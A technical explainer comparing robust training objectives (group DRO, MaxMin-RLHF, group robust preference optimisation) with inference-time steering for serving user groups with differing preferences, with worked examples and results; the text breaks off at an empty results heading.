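# Serving multiple user groups: robust training objectives compared with steering at inference time

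## What is being decided, and when?

Pluralistic alignment is the study of how one AI system can serve people who want different things from it. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because one model may answer users in dozens of countries. When those users disagree, the people who build or run the model need a rule for weighing them against each other. Two families of methods apply such a rule. Robust training uses it to adjust the model's parameters, and the developer then deploys the resulting model. Inference-time steering leaves the parameters unchanged and changes the model's output while it answers.

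*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One user base prefers a reply that affirms their faith, and another prefers a secular one. The same team had 15,000 people in five countries choose among replies to everyday prompts. In every country, people's values ranged widely from traditional to secular, and from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. The 21 language models they tested showed almost none of that range. In English, the models' replies nearly always expressed secular, self-expressive values, which matched only 41% of the human preferences. So when the grieving user types, the model already weights the two user bases in some way, whether or not anybody chose that weighting.

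### From preferences to a policy

A language model does not hold one fixed answer to a prompt. It gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ some probability, and this distribution, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the model's policy. A reward model is a second model that scores a response, $r(x,y)$, on one quality or on behalf of one set of people. Developers usually fit it to comparisons, in which people see two responses and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model is the standard link between the picks and the scores:

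$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.

A developer who simply maximised the score would run into trouble, because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from. The usual objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from a reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage of training:

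$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when the two policies agree, and $\beta$ sets the price of disagreement. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as follows:

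$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for a response by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$, then rescales by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Nearly every method in this field approximates that expression for some choice of $r$. A response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero however high its reward. A small $\beta$ magnifies small differences in reward. A reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds between two responses by 1.2 when $\beta$ is 1, and by 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.1. As $\beta$ approaches zero, so does the probability of every response except the highest-scoring one. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) connect this limit with the way training can turn a slight majority in the data into a strong preference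 for the majority view.

The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids computing this sum. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives, in shorthand, $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a comparison, and it cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. The probability that a person prefers one response to another can then be written entirely in terms of the policy and its reference policy. The developer can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons as an ordinary classification problem, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. A policy trained this way can also serve, together with its reference policy, as a reward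 model, and several steering methods use it in this way.

### Groups and criteria

A group is a set of users whom the developer treats as sharing preferences, such as the residents of a country. A criterion is one quality of a response, such as helpfulness or harmlessness; many papers call it an "objective". The algebra is the same for both. Each group or criterion $i$ has its own reward $r_i$, and a weighted sum combines them:

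$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The set of all weights that satisfy these two conditions is a simplex, which is a line segment for two groups and a triangle for three. Each corner puts all the weight on one group. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this form for criteria in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) use it for groups in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, with training losses in place of rewards, and point out that their "groups" can also be topics or kinds of task. The max-min objective, which makes the lowest score as high as possible, also fits this form, because the lowest of several scores equals the smallest weighted sum that any point on the simplex can produce. That sum is smallest when all the weight is on the lowest scorer.

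Substituting $r_w$ into the closed form gives the probability of each reply in the grieving user's case. Suppose that only two replies are possible, one secular and one spiritual, and that the reference policy gives the secular one 80% of the time. Each group scores its preferred reply 1 and the other 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Equal weights are not neutral here, because the two replies tie on reward and the model still gives the secular reply 80% of the time. If the religious group's weight rises to 0.6, the spiritual reply appears 65% of the time, and at 0.7 it appears 93% of the time. The max-min rule gives the religious group a weight of about 0.57, at which each reply appears half the time. A group's weight is therefore not the same as its share of the output.

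Trade-offs between groups resemble trade-offs between criteria only in their algebra. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns researchers who let criteria vote or bargain as though they were people that "Objectives are not agents". A traveller who trades cost against comfort cares about both, perhaps unequally, and a vote between the two ignores how much each matters to that traveller. When the trade-off is between groups, there is no such single person to ask. The guide does allow a decision-maker who cares about several people to treat each person's welfare as an objective.

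Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two layers by having each stakeholder weigh the criteria in their own way and using a further function to weigh the stakeholders. If both layers are weighted sums, they reduce to a single weighted sum. For example, if group A puts 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, and group B puts 0.5 on each, weighting the groups equally gives 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness. An operator who sets the helpfulness weight to 0.7 has in effect chosen a compromise between the groups, perhaps without knowing that they exist.

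A weighted sum also assumes that a point of reward means the same thing for everyone. In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) caution that people's reported values may not share a scale. This is a particular concern with Bradley-Terry scores because they measure how consistently a group picks one response over another. A group with a mild but unanimous preference gets a wider reward gap than a divided group whose members feel strongly.

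### Four moments for fixing the weights

Years before chatbots were built on large language models, researchers in sequential decision-making were classifying such problems by when the weights become known. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a public transport system that trades travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes constantly. Computing a new plan every day may be infeasible. The planners can instead prepare a set of plans that includes the best one for any price, then choose once they see the price. The survey distinguishes this case from one where the weights are known at the outset and one where nobody can state them, so users have to choose among finished plans. For language models, four moments are worth distinguishing.

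The developer can fix the weights by hand before training. This produces one policy for one weighting, and a different weighting requires another training run. According to Shi and colleagues, such methods need one trained model for each weighting served, while their own method needs one for each criterion. Weights can also be set at this stage without anyone choosing them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* that if a developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward model, the model learns an average that weights each group by its share of the data.

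An adversarial rule can instead set the weights during training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses such a rule to train a model to minimise the loss of whichever group is worst off. The groups and the rule are fixed beforehand, but the weights change until training ends, so it is wrong to describe the method as having "pre-set weights". In the version by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight towards groups with high loss. Sagawa and colleagues contrast this with the older practice of weighting each group by the inverse of its frequency, which fixes the weights before training starts. The group weights influence the trained model's parameters, but they cannot be changed once the model is deployed.

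The third possibility is to leave the choice to the user or operator at deployment. Shi and colleagues, for instance, train one model per criterion and blend the models' predictions during generation, in proportions the user chooses. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for waiting, which is that training-time methods require retraining whenever stakeholders' preferences change. Waiting helps only if someone at deployment knows how to weight the criteria, and Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* that people often do not.

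The algorithm computes new weights for each block of text, which is a short run of words within a response. For each block, it draws several candidate continuations, finds the weights under which the criteria fare worst, and picks the continuation that does best under those weights. It then starts again from equal weights for the next block. A system could instead compute the weights once per prompt by treating the whole response as a single block.

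Son and colleagues use a max-min rule, as group DRO does, but leave the language model's parameters unchanged. Hand-picked weights are also used both before training and at deployment. Comparisons of "robust training" with "inference-time steering" therefore tend to vary both the rule and when it is applied, and an experiment that changes both cannot show which one made the difference.

### What the model should do with disagreement

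Settling the weights still leaves open what a model should produce for a divided public. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets.

- **Overton pluralism**, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, means presenting all the reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, keep current access. Somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance.
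- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first. Somebody has to decide which perspectives are permissible, and broad labels invite stereotypes.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a reference population does. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so do the model's answers. Harmful opinions that are common would then be common in the output, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious reference population.

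Inference-time steering is the natural fit for steerable pluralism because the perspective comes with the request. Robust training can serve it too, if the model is told who is asking. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's identity to the prompt, so religious and secular users can receive different replies, and the max-min rule governs how well the model learns each group's preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues train a single policy for everyone, so the same rule produces a compromise that need not match any of the three kinds of pluralism. In the worked example, that policy gives each reply half the time, whether religious users make up a tenth of the population or nine tenths. Wu and Bodhwani note that improving the worst-off group's welfare is a legitimate aim but does not ensure that the model preserves the full distribution of disagreement.

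Distributional pluralism requires the weights to apply to answers rather than rewards. At inference time, a system can average the answer distributions of several groups, weighted by population share, so that a weight of 0.6 means 60% of answers come from that group's distribution. In training, the method of Dierking and colleagues lets the developer set how often each perspective should appear, and maximises reward subject to staying close to that target. Ordinary preference training appears to make models match human answer distributions less closely. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international survey questions before and after such training, and the trained versions were almost always further from the human answers. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where zero is a perfect match.

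Overton pluralism fits neither family well. Weights determine which response is chosen, whereas an Overton-pluralistic response presents several positions at once, so either family would produce one only if the reward models rewarded breadth. Sorensen and colleagues think that training on human feedback may produce such responses to the extent that users like them, but they also cite evidence that people prefer assertive answers.

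## Why does training on pooled feedback fail smaller groups?

Ordinary preference training ignores who made each comparison, which is why a pooled reward model weights each group by its share of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues derive this average from the training loss. If group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the comparisons and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p_u$, the loss is lowest when the reward model predicts

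$$p^* = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u$$

Suppose, in the grieving user's case, that secular users supply 80% of the comparisons and choose the secular reply nine times in ten. Religious users supply the other 20% and choose the spiritual reply nine times in ten. The pooled probability of choosing the secular reply is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into a lead of 1.05 points. A model fitted only to secular users would give the secular reply a lead of 2.2 points, and one fitted only to religious users would give the spiritual reply the same lead. The pooled model's smaller lead for the secular reply matches neither group's preferences. It correctly predicts 90% of the secular users' choices but only 10% of the religious users'.

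The next stage of training can make this much worse. If the reference policy gives each reply half the time, the trained policy gives the secular reply 74% of the time with $\beta$ at 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it gives the spiritual reply only about once in 35,000 answers. The religious users' disagreement still had a small effect on the reward model, but it has almost none on this policy.

In the milder case, a pooled model picks between two replies with the probabilities it has learned. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that everyone then fares exactly as well, on average, as if the system answered each query by following the choice of a randomly drawn labeller. The proof assumes that people's utilities are linear in fixed features and that the queries in use resemble those in training. A group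 that makes up a fifth of the labellers would then fare as if it decided a fifth of the answers, but it loses even that share when the model is optimized harder for the reward.

A more capable reward model does not help, because it still lacks information about who is choosing. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that when comparisons come from a mixture of groups, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that no reward function can remove. Their lower bound on the error rises with the variance between the groups' preference probabilities and with the share of the smallest group. When that group is tiny, the overall error can be small, and a developer who watches only average accuracy will see little wrong.

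### How much a group loses

Chakraborty and colleagues go further and bound what a group loses in the final policy. They compare the policy trained on the pooled reward with the policy that group $u$ would get if the developer trained for that group alone. They score both by the group's own reward, minus the KL penalty, and call the difference the alignment gap. Their theorem is

$$\text{gap}(u) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi D^2}\;\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)$$

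The key term is $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$, the group's distinctness times one minus its share. With two groups and one pair of replies, $\epsilon$ is the difference between their probabilities of choosing a given reply, which is 0.8 in the example. For religious users the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the distance between the pooled probability of 0.74 and their own 0.10. For secular users it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the distance between 0.74 and 0.90. With more groups, $\epsilon$ measures how much farther group $u$ lies from some reference group than any other group does. The proof therefore applies to the most distinct group, whatever its share, which enters separately through the factor $1-\eta(u)$.

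The remaining terms convert a distance between probabilities into a loss of reward. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear, that is, weighted sums of fixed features of the prompt and response, and that no feature vector is longer than $D$. $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from those features. This eigenvalue is zero if some change to the reward's parameters leaves every reward unchanged, in which case the bound is vacuous. $L_\pi$ is one divided by the smallest probability that the policy gives to any response. For a language model writing paragraphs, that probability is extremely small, so $L_\pi$ is very large and the guaranteed gap is close to zero.

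The last step of the proof also contains a mistake. The preceding line has the squared distance between the pooled and group-specific reward parameters, but the last step inserts the bound on that distance without squaring it. If the rest of the proof holds, the gap grows at least with $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2$. Smaller and more unusual groups still have more to lose, and the theorem is best read as showing that direction rather than an exact rate.

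Chakraborty and colleagues show that training on one pooled reward must leave a distinct group worse off than a policy made for it alone. They call this an impossibility result, but it doesn't rule out a single policy that treats that group better, and they propose one, trained on whichever group is worst off. When groups want incompatible replies, any shared policy still gives at least one group less than its ideal.

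Pooling can fail even when the groups' wishes are compatible. In one experiment, 80% of the simulated users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones, and each group was roughly indifferent to what the other cared about. Short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups. But the language model GPT-2, trained on the pooled reward, wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

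A second experiment varied the groups' shares. One group preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The team fitted a single reward model at each ratio of users and tested how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Ratio of users | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average of the two |
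|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the harm to the minority occurs by a ratio of 2:1, where the model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin flip. The majority gains only six points at 2:1 and nothing more at higher ratios. However, GPT-4 simulated all the annotators by following a written instruction for each group, so the groups' disagreements are very clear-cut.

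Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, report a similar split on Personal-LLM, a benchmark whose users are also simulated. A pooled reward model correctly predicted 88% of majority users' choices and 57% of minority users'. Telling the model about the user did not reliably fix this, as one personalised method raised minority accuracy to 70% and another lowered it to 34%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data, in which common preferences still supply most of the signal.

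### What comparisons leave out

Besides the problem of how pooling weighs people, comparisons may contain little information about how much people care, as already noted for Bradley-Terry scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's feedback but is not available to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator had in mind.

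One example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the grant comes up and 20% gain 20. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 3.2 units. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, mentioning it would lower the average by 0.4. If everyone picks the reply they prefer, both cases produce the same comparisons, 80% against mentioning the grant and 20% in favour, so no algorithm could tell from those comparisons whether mentioning it raises or lowers average utility.

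Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can always recover the ordering of responses by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. Pooled training instead recovers the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative. Average utility may not be the right target, however, and they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

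Pooled feedback can still rank responses by average utility when people disagree. Under mild conditions, it does so if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, as is roughly true of ordinary noise. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this requirement, because the same people gain a great deal from one particular kind of response.

Their remedy is to detect the problem. Distributional preference learning gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In the simplest version, each response $a$ gets a mean $\mu_a$ and a variance $\sigma_a^2$, and the model is fitted so that

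$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some people love and others hate should get a wide distribution. To summarise a whole dataset, they compute $r^2$, the variance of the means divided by that variance plus the average variance within responses. A low value means that much of the variation in scores comes from something the model cannot see.

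They tested this on a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The value of $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined, although nobody had told the model that there were two criteria. The width of the distributions also helped in avoiding harmful replies. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each reply by the low end of its distribution cut this to 13% in one version, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

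This method works well as a warning that there is a problem, but it does not identify the groups or their shares. The impossibility proof also applies to the means it learns, since they come from the same comparisons. The test involved two criteria, so it is only indirect evidence about groups of people.

### What real annotators show

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found less disagreement among human annotators than among simulated users. In the simulated dataset that Chakraborty and colleagues drew on, at least one user dissented on every pair of responses. Five prolific human annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts disagreed on 49% of pairs, and the majority's choice matched each individual's between 81% and 87% of the time. On the human data, a pooled reward model did about as well as most personalised ones. Five people judging summaries are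 a poor test of religious or political conflict, but the result suggests that pooling typically does less harm than simulations imply.

PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by 1,500 people, is more relevant to this problem. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on pooled PRISM choices predicted the choices of people outside the training data 64% of the time. A personalised model in *P-GenRM* (2026) reached 65%, whether accuracy was averaged over samples or over groups of users. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but personalisation does not seem to improve accuracy much here.

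One reason may be that the candidate replies are too similar to reveal how people's preferences differ. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods could not learn traditional or security-minded values from PRISM. When a model samples four replies in the usual way, there is a 60 to 80% chance that none of them expresses such values. In those cases, a religious user has no spiritual reply to choose, and reweighting the data later cannot recover the missing preference. Asking one model to write four replies representing diverse values raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60%.

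Zhang and colleagues used that technique to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment, whose more varied replies make the harm from pooling easier to see. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate set of preferences to each of 2,387 of its annotators, then calculated how each would fare under different rules for choosing replies. Under pooled training, some people would be worse off than if the system chose between replies at random. The same was true of a rule that maximised average utility, so pooling is not the only cause. These results come from a version of the calculation in which people's choices are nearly deterministic, and the team did not train a chatbot on the fitted preferences.

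The choice of raters also matters. In a comparison of US rater panels in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), letting 100 white raters decide looked better for the population as a whole than letting a representative sample of 100 decide, but it left non-white people worse off.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to gender-related prompts. They then trained models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberal raters' feedback scored 0.049 (about five percentage points) higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. Models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher on the same measure than those trained on Black raters'. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower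 on toxicity than those trained on men's. The effects are small, but they held across seven models.

A higher score does not mean that a group is better served, because GPT-4o-mini did the scoring by a single standard for all groups. Black and conservative participants had also rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did, so training on their feedback may have changed the models less.

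How the team handled disagreement made a larger difference. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for the majority vote and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous cases. Averaging the ratings also reduces each reply to one label, yet it gave 0.229, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, and discarding dissent seems to lose useful information. Agreement was also modest within each demographic group, so a reward model fitted to "women" or "conservatives" would still pool people who disagree. The experiment shows that raters' identities affect a model, but Ali and colleagues kept the groups equal in size, so it does not test how a group fares as its share of the data shrinks.

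## How does group robust training work, and does it help the worst-off group?

Before group DRO was applied to preferences, Sagawa and colleagues used it to try to stop classifiers from relying on clues that hold for most examples but fail for the rest. A model trained on bird photographs, for example, may learn that water in the background means a waterbird, and then misclassify waterbirds photographed on land. They treated waterbirds on land as a separate group, with 56 of the 4,795 examples, and trained the model to reduce the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. Other researchers have since applied the same objective to groups of people.

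### The worst-case objective

Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the examples from group $g$. Group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $q$ ranges over all the weights on the simplex. The two sides are equal because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst-off group. The right-hand side describes a game in which one player picks the parameters to make the weighted loss small and the other picks the weights to make it large. This form is useful in practice because the weights can move gradually, whereas the identity of the worst group can flip from one training step to the next.

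In the grieving user's case, the two groups want opposite replies, and each chooses its preferred reply nine times in ten. A reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the reply the person chose. The pooled model predicts the secular reply with probability 0.74, which gives the secular users an average loss of 0.41 and the religious users 1.24. Group DRO would move the prediction to 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. This would greatly reduce the religious users' loss, but the model would then predict both groups' choices no better than a coin flip. A model that received the user's group as an input could reduce both losses to 0.33.

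In this example, a developer could have skipped the game and reached the same prediction by training with equal weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights always exist when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, but finding them requires solving the robust problem first. Neural networks have losses with many valleys, so suitable fixed weights may not exist. In a counterexample with two data points, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

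The usual simpler method is to weight each group by the inverse of its frequency. This came close to group DRO on two image datasets. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on the bird dataset, against 91.4% for group DRO, and 83.3% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, against 88.9%. It didn't help on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. There, inverse-frequency weighting reached 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. A group's size poorly predicts how hard the group is to learn.

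### Why the first attempt failed

Those accuracies came from heavily regularised models, which were prevented from fitting the training data perfectly. Without that regularisation, group DRO mostly had no effect. A large neural network can fit every training example, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so giving more weight to the worst group changes little, even though the model still fails on new examples from the small groups.

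Sagawa and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a penalty on the size of the parameters, up to 10,000 times its usual strength. The other was to stop training early. Worst-group test accuracy (%) changed as follows:

| Dataset | Training | Usual settings | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 60.0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
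| CelebA | Ordinary | 41.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 65.7 | – | 66.0 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 66.4 | – | 77.7 |

Regularisation alone hurt the worst group in both image datasets. When a model cannot fit every example, ordinary training sacrifices the rarest ones because they contribute least to the average loss. Group DRO shifts some of the errors to other examples. With early stopping, it lowered average accuracy by only one to three points compared with ordinary training.

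Even a regularised model overfits small groups more than large ones. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest bird group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. This raises the loss most for the smallest groups. Worst-group accuracy on the birds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

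How far this lesson carries over to preferences depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. If it cannot, and two groups choose opposite replies to the same prompt, the model cannot bring both losses to zero by memorising, so the weights still affect training. If the prompt names the group, a large model can memorise each group's choices separately and bring both losses to zero, so the original problem returns.

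Regularisation also has to be tuned, which requires enough held-out data from the worst group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, retested group DRO and other methods on image classifiers with very little data. They found that tuning was unreliable because the validation set had too few minority examples. They also point out that group labels, which group DRO requires, are often missing.

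### One update of the weights

Ramesh and colleagues brought the objective to preference data with group robust preference optimisation. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm whose groups are sets of responses to one prompt.) They keep the DPO loss and change only how much each group's comparisons count. For a comparison in which someone chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the loss is

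$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The paper's algorithm leaves out the minus sign, although its objective includes it. Anyone who implements the algorithm should restore the sign, because without it the weights would move away from the groups with the highest losses.

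Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw one comparison at random from the whole dataset. It comes from group $g$ with probability $N_g/N$, the group's share of the data.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta\, \ell\, N/N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on this comparison, scaling the adjustment by the group's new weight times $N/N_g$.

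The factor $N/N_g$ cancels the effect of group size, so only the loss can change the weights. A group that supplies a tenth of the data appears in a tenth of the draws, but each of its draws counts ten times as much.

As a simplified example, suppose there are no random draws and both groups are updated at once. The two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.4 and 0.9, and the step size is 1. The exponentials of the losses are 1.49 and 2.46, so the weights after renormalising are about 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stay the same, the next update gives 0.27 and 0.73, and after ten updates the worse-off group holds more than 99% of the weight. The weights depend on the total loss each group has built up since training began, so they stop changing only when the groups' current losses are equal.

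Random draws make the process noisier. With two groups of equal size, $N/N_g$ is 2. If the first comparison comes from the better-off group, that group's weight jumps from 0.5 to 0.69, which is the wrong direction. The errors cancel over many draws only if the step size is small enough that no single draw matters much.

Even without group weights, comparisons that the model gets badly wrong change it more during DPO training, because the gradient of the loss contains a factor equal to the probability that the current policy, treated as a reward model, gives to the wrong choice. The group weight adds further emphasis based on which group made the comparison.

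Ramesh and colleagues also apply the scheme to Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. When a dataset records only one choice per pair of replies, DPO can treat that choice as certain and push the odds without limit, however strong the KL penalty is. IPO sets a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the gap between the two log-ratios in the formula above and penalizes the squared distance from that target. They used this version in their language model experiment.

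Whichever loss the method uses, a group's loss can be high because its members disagree, even if the model serves the group well. Suppose the members of one group split 60 to 40 over a pair of replies. Even a perfect model of that group has a DPO loss of 0.67, because it has no information about which member is choosing. For a group that splits 90 to 10, the lowest possible loss is 0.33. The algorithm will keep moving weight towards the divided group after that group's loss can fall no further, and the other groups' losses can rise as high as 0.67 without making the objective any worse. Comparing each group's loss with the best loss it could achieve would fix this, but would require first training a separate model for each group.

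### Trading the worst case against the average

Ramesh and colleagues accept that the worst-case objective can be too conservative and offer a compromise:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g \;+\; \chi \max_g L_g$$

The first term is a weighted average with fixed weights $\mu_g$, which can be equal for all groups. Setting $\chi$ to 0 gives this average, and setting it to 1 gives group DRO. Each group's effective weight is $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi\alpha_g$, where $\alpha_g$ is the weight from the adversarial rule. With two groups, equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi$ at 0.5, the better-off group keeps a weight of at least 0.25 even if its $\alpha_g$ is 0.

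That floor limits how much an irreconcilably divided group can harm everyone else. But it also requires someone to choose $\chi$ and the fixed weights, and part of the appeal of the max-min rule was that nobody had to pick numbers. Ramesh and colleagues leave the tuning of $\chi$ to future work.

### Clustering users and learning their rewards

Group robust preference optimisation requires a group label for each person, whereas MaxMin-RLHF, proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues, requires only a record of which comparisons came from the same person. It finds the groups by expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting a mixture when the component each observation belongs to is unknown. The developer picks the number of clusters and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every user to the cluster whose reward model gives the highest probability to that user's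 choices. It then refits each reward model on the comparisons from its assigned users, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. In each round, the algorithm estimates the average reward, less the KL penalty, that the current policy earns from each cluster's reward model. It then updates the policy to raise the reward of the cluster with the lowest estimate, giving that cluster all the weight. The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier version of group DRO that worked like this unstable in some settings, so they adopted weights that change gradually.

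Rewards from different clusters may not be comparable, because each reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant. Under the Bradley-Terry model only differences in score matter, so adding 5 to every score from one cluster's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it can change which cluster looks worst off. A cluster whose scores happen to be higher may never receive an update, and neither of the two published algorithms puts the reward models on a common scale. Ramesh and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the DPO loss depends only on differences, but it can treat a divided group as a neglected one.

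Ramesh and colleagues name the group in the prompt, so a sufficiently flexible policy could give every group what it wants. They prove that the robust and ordinary KL-penalised objectives then have the same solution. The group weights matter only because data and model capacity are limited.

### Results on preference data

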